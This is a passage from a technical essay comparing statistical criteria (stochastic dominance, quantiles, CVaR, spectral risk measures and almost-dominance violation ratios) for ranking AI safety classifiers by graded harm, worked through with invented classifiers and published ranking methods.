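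Ranking the candidates on each criterion and then combining the ranks can give incoherent results. Gordienko and colleagues compared each pair of models on a language model benchmark by which did better on most criteria. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three criteria. They found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Average ranks avoid cycles, but the order of two candidates can then depend on a third. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, one classifier scores 0.8 on three data sets and 0.6 on two, while another scores 0.6 on the three and 0.8 on the two. The first has the better average rank. If a third classifier is added that scores 0.9 on the three data sets and 0.7 on the two, the second has a better average rank than the first.

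Generalized dominance has neither defect. It can't produce strict cycles, and whether X dominates Y depends only on X and Y. But it requires values to be comparable across data sets, so "severe" has to mean the same thing in every benchmark. It also often leaves more than one candidate. A, B and C have the same false alarm rate, so only their harm distributions matter, and the front consists of A and C. Choosing between those two requires judging how much worse severe harm is than minor harm.

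## Quantiles and tail averages when neither classifier dominates

An operator usually has to deploy one classifier, and dominance leaves A and B unranked. Summarizing each harm distribution with a single number always gives an answer, even if the answer is sometimes a tie. The mean, every quantile and CVaR at every level respect first-order dominance, so none of them will ever put B ahead of C. Two of these numbers can rank a pair in opposite orders only if the pair's curves cross, as they do for A and B:

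| Criterion | A | B | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 0.100 | 0.080 | B |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 0 | B |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 99.63% quantile | 10 | 1 | B |
| 99.9% quantile | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 99.97% quantile | 10 | 100 | A |
| CVaR at 95% | 1.72 | 1.60 | B |
| CVaR at 99% | 4.60 | 7.66 | A |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 10 | 46 | A |

B has the lower quantile from 93.6% to 98.66%, and also from 99.6% to 99.66% because it lets through slightly fewer harms that are serious or worse. A has the lower quantile only above 99.96%, and the two are tied at all other levels. Using a high quantile therefore doesn't guarantee that the ranking reflects severe harm. B still ranks first at the 99.63% quantile, which concerns the worst four inputs in a thousand.

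CVaR at 99% averages the loss over the worst 1% of inputs. For A, these are the 0.4% that cause serious harm and another 0.6% that cause minor harm, so the average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. For B, the average is 0.04 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.66 × 1 = 7.66. The two classifiers have the same CVaR, about 1.82, at the 95.6% level. A has the lower CVaR at every level above that, and B at every level below. The ranking of A and C, the two classifiers on the GSD-front, also depends on the level: A has the lower CVaR above 98.7%, and C below.

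### Which failures a quantile can register

The quantile at level p is above t exactly when fewer than a share p of the inputs have a loss of at most t. That share is 1 − P(L > t), so the quantile is above t only if

p > 1 − P(L > t).

A quantile therefore reflects a kind of failure only if its level exceeds 1 minus the share of inputs that fail at least that badly. B lets through severe harm on 0.04% of inputs, so only quantiles above 99.96% reflect it. For a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, the level would have to exceed 99.9999%.

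Below the required level, a quantile can be a worse guide to rare disasters than the mean. If an update to B blocks all its severe harms and changes nothing else, its mean harm halves from 0.08 to 0.04, but its 95%, 99% and 99.9% quantiles stay the same. If B instead keeps its severe harms, and each turns out to be a loss of a million rather than 100, its mean harm rises to about 400, and the same three quantiles still don't change. Evaluators who replace the mean with a 99% quantile because they worry about rare severe failures may end up with a measure that those failures don't affect.

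On a yes-or-no benchmark, a quantile gives even less information. The 95% quantile is 0 if the miss rate is at most 5%, and 1 otherwise. B and C therefore tie at 0, and a classifier that misses 6% of inputs ties with one that misses 60%. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) describes the same effect for statistical decisions with two possible losses, where the mean changes in proportion to the probability of error but a quantile is a step function of it.

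One partial remedy is to compute quantiles separately for each category of harm. For example, all of B's severe harms might come from prompts about chemical weapons, which make up 1% of the harmful population. If B lets through severe harm on 4% of those prompts, the category's 99% quantile is 100, although the overall one is 1. This remedy works only if evaluators know which categories to examine, and the separate quantiles can't be combined into an overall quantile the way category means can be combined into an overall mean by weighted averaging. Quantiles therefore fail the law of iterated expectation, a defect that *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists alongside their lack of additivity.

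### When the mean and the tail disagree

Write Q_A(p) and Q_B(p) for the two quantiles at level p. The mean is the average height of the posts, so the difference between two means is the average difference in height at the same position along the row:

mean harm of A − mean harm of B = ∫ (Q_A(p) − Q_B(p)) dp, taken from p = 0 to 1.

Only three stretches of the row contribute:

| Levels | Width | Q_A − Q_B | Contribution |
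|---|---|---|---|
| 93.6% to 98.66% | 5.06% | 1 | 0.0506 |
| 99.6% to 99.66% | 0.06% | 9 | 0.0054 |
| 99.96% to 100% | 0.04% | −90 | −0.0360 |
| Total | | | 0.0200 |

The mean ranks B first because the gaps in B's favour add up to 0.056 and those in A's favour to 0.036. A large gap over a narrow range of levels can outweigh a small gap over a wide range, so the number of levels at which each classifier is better doesn't determine this ranking.

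CVaR at level p uses the same gaps but counts only those from p upwards. Integrating them from p to 1 gives (1 − p) times the difference between the two CVaRs. The difference in means is the sum of this upper part and a lower part, the integral from 0 to p. The mean and CVaR at p give opposite rankings exactly when the two parts have opposite signs and the lower part is larger in size. At 99%, the lower part is 0.0506 in B's favour and the upper part is 0.0306 in A's favour, so the mean favours B and CVaR favours A.

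When the curves cross once, as A's and B's do, A has second-order dominance if the gaps in its favour at the top add up to at least as much as the gaps in B's favour below them. A's CVaR is then no higher than B's at any level. If they add up to less, the CVaR ranking changes exactly once as the level falls from 100% to 0. A gains second-order dominance over B once a severe harm has a loss of 150, because the gaps in A's favour then add up to 0.056, the same as the gaps in B's favour. When curves cross several times, the CVaR ranking can change more than once, so evaluators should plot the CVaRs over a range of levels before relying on a single one.

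Manski and Tetenov found a crossing of this kind with the James–Stein estimator, a famous result in statistics. It estimates three unknown numbers from one noisy measurement of each, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The estimator multiplies all three measurements by 1 − 1/r², where r² is the sum of their squares. Its mean loss is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true numbers are. But when Manski and Tetenov simulated 100 million cases with all three true numbers equal to zero, the two loss distributions crossed at a loss of about 12, and larger losses were more common with the James–Stein estimator. These occur when the measurements are very close to zero, because the multiplier is then a large negative number that flips their signs and puts the estimates far from zero. A modified version that sets negative multipliers to zero appeared to dominate the raw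 measurements at every setting they tried. Classifiers may allow similar repairs. If B's severe harms all came from one defect, fixing it would leave B better than A at every threshold.

### The case for quantiles

The main argument for quantiles is that they require only an agreed order of harms. Manski made this argument in *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988), which studies two rules for choosing between uncertain options. The first picks the option with the best quantile at a chosen level, and the second picks the option most likely to exceed a fixed critical value. As with first-order dominance, neither rule's ranking changes if we relabel the outcomes with other numbers in the same order.

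For harm, the first rule compares "serious" for A with "severe" for B at the 99.97% level, without the evaluator having to give either grade a number. The second rule ranks classifiers by the share of inputs whose loss exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at "serious", A comes first, followed by C and then B. Both rules use the same curve, but the first fixes the share of inputs and the second fixes the severity. Fixing the severity has a clear advantage for safety, because a severe harm then affects the result however rare it is. But the second rule leaves out everything at or below the threshold, so A would tie with a classifier that lets through every insult and no severe harm.

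*An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers, 2009) shows that quantiles are essentially the only summaries that meet three conditions. The first, ordinal covariance, requires that if we transform all the losses by a continuous, strictly increasing function, the summary changes by the same function. The second is that the summary respects first-order dominance, and the third is a technical continuity condition.

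The mean fails the first condition. A's losses are 0, 1 and 10, and its mean is 0.1. An increasing relabelling can leave 0, 1 and 10 unchanged but move 0.1 to 0.5. A's distribution stays the same, so its mean is still 0.1, but ordinal covariance would require 0.5. The same argument rules out any summary that falls strictly between losses that occur. The summary has to be one of those losses, and the full proof shows that it must be at the same position along the row for every distribution.

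*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) reduces the three conditions to one. It also allows relabellings that are flat in places, which make some different losses equal. Any summary that changes in the same way as the losses under all these relabellings is a quantile, and it respects dominance without a separate assumption.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derived both the quantile rule and a person's beliefs about probabilities from five axioms about that person's choices. The central axiom concerns a pivotal event, roughly the scenario the person treats as typical. Outcomes in other scenarios can change without affecting the choice, as long as those better than the pivotal outcome stay better and those worse than it stay worse.

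The level then expresses how cautious the person is. The most cautious rule is to judge a choice only by its worst possible outcome. Rostek notes that this rule would stop people from driving or investing. It is also a poor rule for classifiers because it can't separate B and C, which both have a worst loss of 100, even though C dominates B. Intermediate quantiles are less cautious. Apart from ties, the choice between A and B depends on whether the level is below or above the crossing.

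Quantiles are also robust, because a few extreme values hardly change them. They exist for every distribution, whereas a mean can be infinite if extreme losses are common enough. Rostek argues that quantiles suit categorical outcomes, where the decision would otherwise depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. Severity grades are outcomes of this kind, so there is a good case for using quantiles when nobody can defend scoring the grades 1, 10 and 100.

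### Two objections to quantiles

The first objection to ranking classifiers by a quantile is that all the losses above the quantile could become a thousand times worse without changing the ranking. This follows from the same property that makes quantiles robust, which Bellini and Peri (2021) call locality in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*. If we move probability around entirely above the quantile, or entirely below it, the quantile stays the same.

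Λ-quantiles generalize quantiles by letting the required level depend on the size of the loss. Bellini and Peri's theorem covers levels that stay the same or fall as the loss grows, and these measures are still local. A safety rule that requires worse harms to be rarer would need levels that rise with the loss, and the different ways of writing the definition may then disagree. It is simpler to set a separate limit for each grade, such as at most 7% for any harm, 0.5% for serious or severe harm and 0.01% for severe harm. A meets these limits, while B and C fail the last one. Such limits cover the whole severity scale, but they only sort classifiers into passes and failures.

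The second objection comes from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For losses, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** If X's loss is never higher than Y's in any case, X's risk is no higher.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two losses added together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.
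- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.

Quantiles satisfy all of these except subadditivity. *Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* gives the example of a loan with a chance of default below 1%. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because the bank has at least a 99% chance of losing nothing. A portfolio of many such loans will almost certainly include some defaults, so its value at risk is positive even though each loan's is zero.

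Something similar happens with B, whose 99.95% quantile is 10. If two harmful inputs have independent losses, perhaps because they come from two different products guarded by B, the chance that at least one causes severe harm is about 0.08%. That is more than 0.05%, so the 99.95% quantile of the combined loss is 100. Two teams could each report a figure of 10 while the company's figure for the combined loss is 100. Losses from an attacker's repeated attempts add up in the same way.

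The coherence objection applies when an operator uses the quantile as a budget for total harm across products or over time, because losses are then added. It has little force when classifiers are ranked on one shared population, since the ranking doesn't add losses. Merging test sets doesn't cause the problem either. If a classifier's 99% quantile is at most 10 on each of two test sets, then at least 99% of the inputs in each have a loss of at most 10. The same is true of the merged set, so its 99% quantile is also at most 10.

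Rostek instead replies that banks mostly use value at risk as a constraint while they maximize average returns, and that subadditivity matters to them because they value diversification. Someone who actually ranks options by a quantile has no preference for diversification, so violating subadditivity is not inconsistent for them. But Rostek accepts the consequence and advises against quantiles where the spread of outcomes is a concern. For safety classifiers, this concession matters more than the defence, because B's severe harms lie beyond the quantile, and those harms are the reason for looking past the average.

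### CVaR and spectral risk measures

In finance, the solution was to average the losses beyond the quantile, which gives CVaR, often called expected shortfall. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* proves that it is subadditive for every distribution of losses. In the example of two inputs, B's CVaR at 99.95% is 82 for each input and about 100 for the combined loss, below the sum of 164. Banking regulators have since proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, though Fadina and colleagues note that value at risk is still widely used.

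Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, asked which other weighted averages of quantiles are coherent. Give each level p a weight φ(p) and define

risk of L = ∫ φ(p) Q(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to 1.

Acerbi proved that this measure is coherent if and only if the weights are never negative, average 1 and never fall as the loss rises. Measures that meet these conditions are called spectral risk measures. The mean is a spectral risk measure with a weight of 1 at every level. CVaR at level p is another, with a weight of 0 below p and 1/(1 − p) above it. A quantile is not, because it puts all its weight on one level and none on the worse levels.

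A small example shows why weights that fall as losses get worse break subadditivity. Take two equally large groups of inputs, with zero loss on all other inputs. One product causes losses of 4 on the first group and 6 on the second, and another causes losses of 2 and 1, so their combined losses are 6 and 7. Let v be the weight on the worst group-sized slice of losses and u the weight on the next-worst slice. Leaving out the common group size, the separate risks are 4u + 6v and u + 2v, which add up to 5u + 8v. The combined risk is 6u + 7v, which exceeds that sum by u − v. Subadditivity therefore fails when the worse slice has the smaller weight.

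Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so X has second-order dominance over Y exactly when every spectral measure ranks X at least as well as Y. Choosing one spectral measure can settle the pairs that second-order dominance leaves open. For A and B, suppose each input in the worst 1% gets the same weight and every other input gets a single lower weight. A modest emphasis on the tail is enough to reverse the ranking by the mean, since A ranks first if the higher weight is more than 0.0506/0.0306, or about 1.65, times the lower one.

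The theorem leaves the choice of weights open. Acerbi treats them as an expression of the investor's attitude to risk, with no natural choice on purely financial grounds. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) interprets a spectral measure as a combination of the views of people who care about different quantile levels. On a safety committee, for example, one member might watch the 95% quantile and another the 99.97% quantile. The combined weights are coherent only if higher levels get at least as much support as lower ones, so simply averaging the views of a committee whose members mostly watch the 95% quantile would not produce a coherent measure.

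In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to training a language model, using a learned score for how harmful each answer is. They suggest that a medical system may need weights concentrated on the worst answers, while a general assistant could spread them more evenly. Although their basic training constraint is linked to dominance, a new model can meet it without dominating the old one. The constraint requires the quantile gaps in the new model's favour to reach a set total but does not subtract the gaps against it, so the two models' curves can cross. Classifier A would pass such a test against B with a total of 0.036, despite its higher mean harm.

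### Computing CVaR from graded losses

With a finite test set, a spectral measure is a weighted sum of the sorted losses. CVaR needs some care when many inputs share the same loss, as they do on a scale with a few grades. The quantile may then fall in the middle of a large group of ties, only part of which belongs to the worst 1%. One safe formula is

CVaR at p = q + (average excess of the loss over q) / (1 − p),

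where q is the quantile at p and inputs with a loss below q count as having no excess. For A at 99%, q is 1 and the average excess is 0.004 × 9 = 0.036, which gives 1 + 3.6 = 4.6.

A common shortcut averages all losses at or above the quantile. For A, this average covers every input that causes harm, 6.4% of the total, and is 1.56 instead of 4.6. For B, it is 5.97 instead of 7.66. The two calculations agree for continuous losses, but *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* points out that the shortcut is not subadditive in general. That paper equates expected shortfall with the CVaR of Rockafellar and Uryasev, while Acerbi uses "CVaR" for the shortcut, so evaluators who publish a CVaR should include the formula.

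### The price of a tail average

Like second-order dominance, CVaR depends on the distances between grades. If minor and serious harms keep their losses of 1 and 10, CVaR at 99% ranks A ahead of B when the loss for a severe harm is above 23.5, while the mean does so only above 150. Between 23.5 and 150 the two criteria disagree, and below 23.5 both rank B first. Someone who prefers A because of its CVaR at 99% still has to justify a loss above 23.5 for severe harms, though this is much less extreme than the loss needed to prefer A by the mean.

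That requirement can disappear at levels far enough into the tail. Above the 99.66% level, A's worst inputs all cause serious harm, while B's cause serious or severe harm, so A has the lower CVaR for any loss that scores severe harm as worse than serious harm. In general, if two curves cross once, every CVaR at a level above the crossing gives the same ranking for any numbers that keep the grades in order. But a higher level leaves fewer test inputs in the average, which increases the estimation error.

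Tail averages are also sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose A's results on 10,000 harmful inputs match its stated shares exactly, but a judge model wrongly gives a loss of 100 to four inputs that caused no harm. A's CVaR at 99% rises from 4.6 to 8.56, which puts it behind B. Its mean harm rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Its 99% and 99.9% quantiles don't change, and they wouldn't change if the four severe harms were real either. Because a few inputs can decide a ranking by CVaR, people should check the inputs with the highest losses by hand for both classifiers. They should also look for severe answers that the judge scored too low, because a missed severe harm distorts the tail average as much as an invented one.

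## Near-dominance scores that produce a full ranking

Suppose a fix to C blocks all its severe harms and changes nothing else. C then dominates A, because it lets through fewer minor and serious harms and neither classifier lets through a severe one. If the fix misses one severe harm per million inputs, C no longer dominates A, although A still lets through almost six times as many harmful inputs. Near-dominance scores measure how far a pair is from dominance, so an exception this small hardly affects them. Some of them also rank pairs like A and B, without requiring a choice of quantile or CVaR level.

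### The violation ratio

Economists faced the same problem with investments. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare a guaranteed dollar with a gamble that pays a million dollars 99% of the time and nothing otherwise. Neither option dominates, because the gamble usually pays more than a dollar but can pay less. Someone who sees no value in money beyond the first dollar would choose the guaranteed dollar. Leshno and Levy exclude such preferences as extreme, and say that one option almost dominates another if everyone with the remaining preferences would choose it.

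Whether this holds depends on the violation ratio. For losses, the ratio for the claim "X dominates Y" is

violation ratio = ∫ (Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p))₊ dp / ∫ |Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p)| dp,

where both integrals run from p = 0 to 1, and (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds up the gaps at the positions where X's post is taller than Y's, and the denominator adds up all the gaps. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. The ratios for a claim and its reverse always add up to 1.

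The ratio for the gamble in the dollar example, with the signs reversed for gains, is about one in 100 million. The repaired C with one severe harm per million inputs has a ratio of about 0.001 against A. The gaps against the claim "B dominates A" add up to 0.036 and those in its favour add up to 0.056, so the ratio is 0.036/0.092, or 0.39. The original C has a ratio of 0.21 against A and 0 against B.

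### Why one half means equal mean harm

For the claim "X dominates Y", let G be the total of the gaps in X's favour and V the total of the gaps against it. The ratio is V/(V + G). Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, use the identity

mean harm of Y − mean harm of X = G − V,

which follows from the fact that a difference in means is the average gap between the quantile curves. The ratio is below one half exactly when V is less than G, and by the identity this happens exactly when X has the lower mean harm. So for two classifiers, choosing the one with a ratio below one half is the same as choosing the one with the lower mean harm. B's ratio of 0.39 against A therefore agrees with its lower mean harm.

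The exact value also shows how much the severity weights could change before the ranking did. X does at least as well as Y under every weighting in which an extra unit of loss counts at most G/V times as much at one severity as at another. For B against A, G/V is about 1.56. If each unit of loss between "serious" and "severe" counts 1.56 times as much as each unit below "serious", a severe harm weighs 10 + 90 × 1.56, or about 150 minor harms. This is the same break-even point as in the comparison of means. For C against A, the factor is 3.8, and a ratio of 0.05 would allow a factor of 19.

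Leshno and Levy accept that the largest tolerable ratio is subjective. They suggest finding it experimentally by raising the top payoff of one option until, say, 95% of people choose it, then calculating the ratio at that point. A safety committee could do something similar, but it might as well decide how many minor harms equal a severe one, because it could then rank the classifiers directly by mean harm.

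The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the total gap. A classifier identical to B except that it blocks one more minor harm per million inputs has a ratio of 0 against B, just as C does. Evaluators who publish a violation ratio should therefore also publish the total gap or the difference in mean harm.

### Squaring the gaps

Most machine learning papers that use almost dominance follow a different formula, from del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*. Optimal transport studies the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here, the task is to change the heights of X's posts into those of Y's, and changing a post costs the square of the change in height. The cheapest plan keeps the posts in order, so the total cost is the integral of the squared quantile gaps. The new violation ratio is the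 share of this cost that comes from positions where X's post is taller:

squared violation ratio = ∫ (Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p))₊² dp / ∫ (Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p))² dp.

The two formulas give opposite results for A and B:

| Levels | Better classifier | Gap in loss | Width × gap | Width × squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.6% to 98.66% | B | 1 | 0.0506 | 0.0506 |
| 99.6% to 99.66% | B | 9 | 0.0054 | 0.0486 |
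| 99.96% to 100% | A | 90 | 0.0360 | 3.2400 |
| Ratio for "B dominates A" | | | 0.39 | 0.97 |

B ranks ahead of A when the score uses absolute gaps, but with squared gaps A comes very close to dominating B, with a ratio of 0.03. Raising the exponent on the gaps from 1 to about 1.1 is enough to reverse the order.

Squaring the gaps gives severe harms more weight in a way that is hard to see. With squared gaps, A ranks first if a severe harm has a loss above about 26, compared with 150 for absolute gaps. An evaluator who thinks severe harms deserve more weight can instead assign them a higher loss, which others can see and dispute.

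Del Barrio and colleagues preferred squares for a statistical reason: they proved a theorem about the sampling error of the squared ratio, and noted that no such result was available for Leshno and Levy's version. They illustrated the squared ratio with normal distributions, where it falls below one half exactly when the mean is better, as the ratio of absolute gaps does. That agreement depends on the symmetry of normal distributions, whereas harm distributions are far from symmetric.

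### Squared ratios can rank in circles

A usable ranking should be transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. Müller and Wiesel show that the squared ratio can fail this condition. In their example, the ratio is 1/11 for X against Y and for Y against Z, but 1/6 for X against Z. With a threshold of 1/10, X almost dominates Y and Y almost dominates Z, but X does not almost dominate Z. The violations in the two steps affect the same 1% of outcomes, so the two gaps of 1 add up to 2, and the squared gap rises from 1 to 4.

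It is even possible to get a full circle. Suppose that three more invented classifiers each have three equally common losses:

| Classifier | Lowest loss | Middle loss | Highest loss | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 12 | 21 | 11 |
| J | 1 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| K | 2 | 11 | 20 | 11 |

H is better than K by 2 at one position and worse by 1 at the other two, so the squared ratio for H against K is 2/6, or one third. By the same calculation, K beats J and J beats H, each with a ratio of one third. With absolute gaps, every ratio is one half, which correctly reflects the equal means.

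Absolute gaps never produce circular rankings, and Müller and Wiesel prove that any fixed threshold below one half gives a consistent order, though it leaves some pairs unranked. They extend this order to several criteria. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) also handles several criteria, but it uses a ratio of transport costs, and Müller and Wiesel note that orders based on thresholds for such ratios need not be transitive.

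### Comparing trained networks

*Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) brought the squared ratio to language processing. It compared two optimizers, Adam and RMSprop, using thousands of accuracy scores for a model that labels parts of speech. Adam had the higher mean (92.2% against 91.9%) and the higher minimum, while RMSprop had the higher median (93.5% against 93.2%) and the higher maximum. The ratio summarizes such mixed results in a single number.

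Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) turned the test into a software package, *deep-significance*. It calculates the squared ratio from two sets of scores, estimates its sampling error, and reports an upper confidence bound. If the bound is below a threshold of at most 0.5, the user can claim that one algorithm is better. Ulmer and colleagues recommend 0.2, based on simulations. When both sets of scores came from the same distribution, the test produced false positives no more often than standard tests did. However, it missed real differences more often.

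Researchers use different thresholds. *NeuralSolver* (2024), a paper on networks that learn algorithms, uses the term "stochastically dominant" only for a bound of 0.

These tests usually compare one score per training run, so they show whether a training method tends to produce better models. An operator choosing between two finished classifiers needs to compare their losses on individual inputs instead, because a training method can be reliable from run to run and still produce classifiers that let through rare severe harms.

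### A full ranking of many models

With more than two models, it is hard to find one threshold that gives a consistent order. Nitsure and colleagues avoid thresholds by averaging. Their method for ranking k language models has six steps:

1. **Combine the metrics.** They replace each metric value with the share of all the models' pooled results that are no better. Each answer's overall score, which they call a metrics portfolio, is a weighted geometric mean of these shares.
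2. **Compare every pair.** They calculate squared violation ratios from the quantiles for first-order dominance. For second-order dominance, they use the running total of the worst results. With losses, this is the total loss in the worst share s of inputs, for every s from 0 to 1.
3. **Average each model's ratios.** A model's one-versus-all ratio is the average of its violation ratios against the k − 1 others. Lower is better.
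4. **Estimate the sampling error.** They use the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from each model's results and recalculates the ratios 1,000 times.
5. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Their algorithm divides by k², so for 12 models a level of 5% becomes about 0.035%.
6. **Count the wins.** One model beats another if its one-versus-all ratio is significantly lower. A Borda count then ranks the models by their number of wins.

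For two models, steps 2 and 3 reduce to checking whether the squared ratio is below one half. The definition of the second-order ratio has changed twice. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gave a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's original theorem for the second-order case and corrected the definition. Nitsure and colleagues then replaced the absolute gaps in the corrected version with squared ones.

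### Results for instructions and toxicity

In their first experiment, Nitsure and colleagues ranked 12 language models on 5,000 test items from Mix-Instruct, a collection of instructions with expected answers. Their eight automatic metrics measure how well an answer matches the expected one. Open Assistant came first under every method, but the position of Flan-T5 varied widely:

| Ranking method | Rank of Flan-T5 out of 12 |
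|---|---|
| Mean win rate, combined score | 6 |
| Mean win rate, separate metrics | 5 |
| First-order ratio, combined score | 11 |
| First-order ratio, separate metrics | 8 |
| Second-order ratio, combined score | 12 |
| Second-order ratio, separate metrics | 12 |
| First-order ratio, ChatGPT as judge | 12 |
| Second-order ratio, ChatGPT as judge | 11 |

Nitsure and colleagues conclude that win rates, which public leaderboards often use, can overrate a risky model because they don't reflect how bad its worst answers are. This is a fair criticism, but a win rate is not a mean. They define one win rate as the share of competitors whose average score a model beats, and another as the share of inputs on which it does at least as well as every competitor. On a single score, the first gives the same order as the mean, but the second can differ from it completely because a narrow win counts as much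 as a huge one. Flan-T5's middling rank is therefore evidence against ranking by the mean only if it came from the first version. The scores also measure answer quality, not harm.

The second experiment measured toxicity, which is closer to safety. Five models (three sizes of Llama 2, MPT-30B and Falcon-40B) each completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts ten times. Perspective API, an automatic service, rated the results on six metrics, such as insults and threats. With toxic and non-toxic prompts combined, the first- and second-order rankings were identical. For the completions alone, the order from least to most toxic was MPT-30B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon-40B and Llama 2 70B.

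On the toxic prompts, the choice of text to rate affected the ranking far more than the choice between first- and second-order dominance. Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when the service rated only the completion, but first when it rated the prompt and completion together. MPT-30B moved the other way, from first to fourth. The two orders of dominance sometimes gave different rankings on the separate sets of prompts. In one case, on the non-toxic prompts, MPT-30B ranked first by the first-order ratio and fourth by the second-order ratio.

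### Applying the method to A, B and C

A single harm score needs no combining, so we can start from step 2. The one-versus-all ratios below use the exact shares, without sampling error:

| Violation ratio | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, absolute gaps | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.103 | C, B, A |
| First-order, squared gaps | 0.069 | 0.985 | 0.445 | A, C, B |
| Second-order, squared gaps | 0.971 | 0.529 | 0.000 | C, B, A |

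The second-order ratio for B against A is only 0.06, which favors B even though B is the one that lets through severe harms. Nitsure and colleagues recommend this ratio because it should be more sensitive to the worst results, but here it is less sensitive to them because most inputs cause no harm. After the worst 6.4% of inputs, each classifier's running total has reached its mean harm and stays there. Over the remaining 93.6% of shares, the ratio therefore reflects only that B's mean harm is lower by 0.020. A has the lower total only for shares up to 4.4%. When harm is rare, the second-order ratio is close to a comparison of means, unless the means are almost equal.

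Another problem with averaging over competitors is that the order of two classifiers can depend on a third, as with average ranks. Suppose the loss for a severe harm is 110 instead of 100. B still has a lower mean harm than A (0.084 versus 0.100), and its absolute violation ratio against A is 0.42. If A and B are the only candidates, B ranks first. With C included, the one-versus-all ratios are 0.68 for A and 0.71 for B, so A moves ahead. B's average is worse because C dominates B, which gives B a ratio of 1 in that comparison.

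Step 1 can have an even larger effect. If we apply it to the harm score alone, an input with no harm scores 1, a minor harm 0.030, a serious harm 0.003 and a severe harm 0.0002. Minor and severe harms get almost the same score because both are rare in the pooled results. The squared first-order ratio for B against A drops from 0.97 to less than one in ten million. Pooling preserves the order of the grades, which is enough for exact dominance, but violation ratios also depend on the distances between grades. We therefore recommend skipping this step when there is only one harm score.

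### Sampling error and lost information

Graded harm data violate the assumptions of the theorems behind these tests. Del Barrio and colleagues assume that the possible values form an interval without gaps, and Nitsure and colleagues assume a smooth probability density. The losses of A, B and C take only four values, and at least 93.6% of the losses are zero. The violation ratios are still well defined, but the theorems don't guarantee the tests' error rates on this data.

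Nitsure and colleagues also prove that the bootstrap estimates the sampling error correctly under weaker conditions, which graded losses can meet. But the proof covers a ratio that squares the gaps between distribution functions, while the method uses one that squares the gaps between quantiles. For B against A, the ratio in the proof is 0.006, which puts B first, and the method's ratio is 0.97, which puts A first. They differ because squaring differences in shares of inputs emphasizes harms that affect many inputs, while squaring differences in loss emphasizes severe harms.

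The bootstrap also can't produce a severe harm that is missing from the test set. In a random sample of 1,000 harmful inputs, there is a 67% chance that B lets through no severe harms. Every resample would then show none, so B could appear to dominate A with no sign of uncertainty about severe harms.

Even with unlimited data, a full ranking doesn't show which pairs are incomparable, because the Borda count reduces each comparison to a win or no win. The order "A, C, B" does not show that C is better than B at every threshold, while A is better than C only if severe harms get enough weight. The pairwise ratios show this difference, since the squared ratio is 0 for C against B and 0.11 for A against C. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) treats this graded information as an advantage of almost dominance over exact dominance. A table of pairwise ratios, with a note of where each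 pair's curves cross, would preserve it.

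## When average harm is the right basis for a ranking

Most of the criteria that put A ahead of B give severe harms more influence than their scores alone would. An operator who wants to minimize total harm has a strong case for using mean harm instead. This case assumes that harms add up, that the scores measure severity correctly, and that many inputs arrive independently from the tested population.

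### The argument from aggregation

If all four premises hold, a million harmful inputs cause total harm of about 100,000 with A and 80,000 with B. B lets through about 400 severe harms, which contribute 40,000 to its total. A lets through none, but it exceeds B by 50,000 minor harms and 1,000 serious ones, which together contribute 60,000. An operator who chooses A therefore avoids the severe harms but causes more harm overall, by the operator's own scores.

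Chance hardly matters at this scale. The standard deviation of the total is about 670 for A and 2,070 for B, so the gap of 20,000 is roughly nine times the standard deviation of the difference. Chance matters more with fewer inputs. B has the lower total about 68% of the time with 1,000 inputs, 82% with 10,000 and more than 99% with 100,000.

Over many inputs, tail criteria also rank classifiers much as the mean does, provided that the operator applies them to total harm. Cherny and Madan, in *Coherent measurement of factor risks*, show that a spectral risk measure of the average of many independent losses approaches the mean if the measure's weights are bounded. CVaR at 99% ranks A first for a single input but B first for the total over a million inputs, where it is about 101,800 for A and 85,500 for B. Even an operator who cares only about the worst 1% of years should then choose B, because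 B's harm in those years is barely above its average.

### Criteria that separate teams can share

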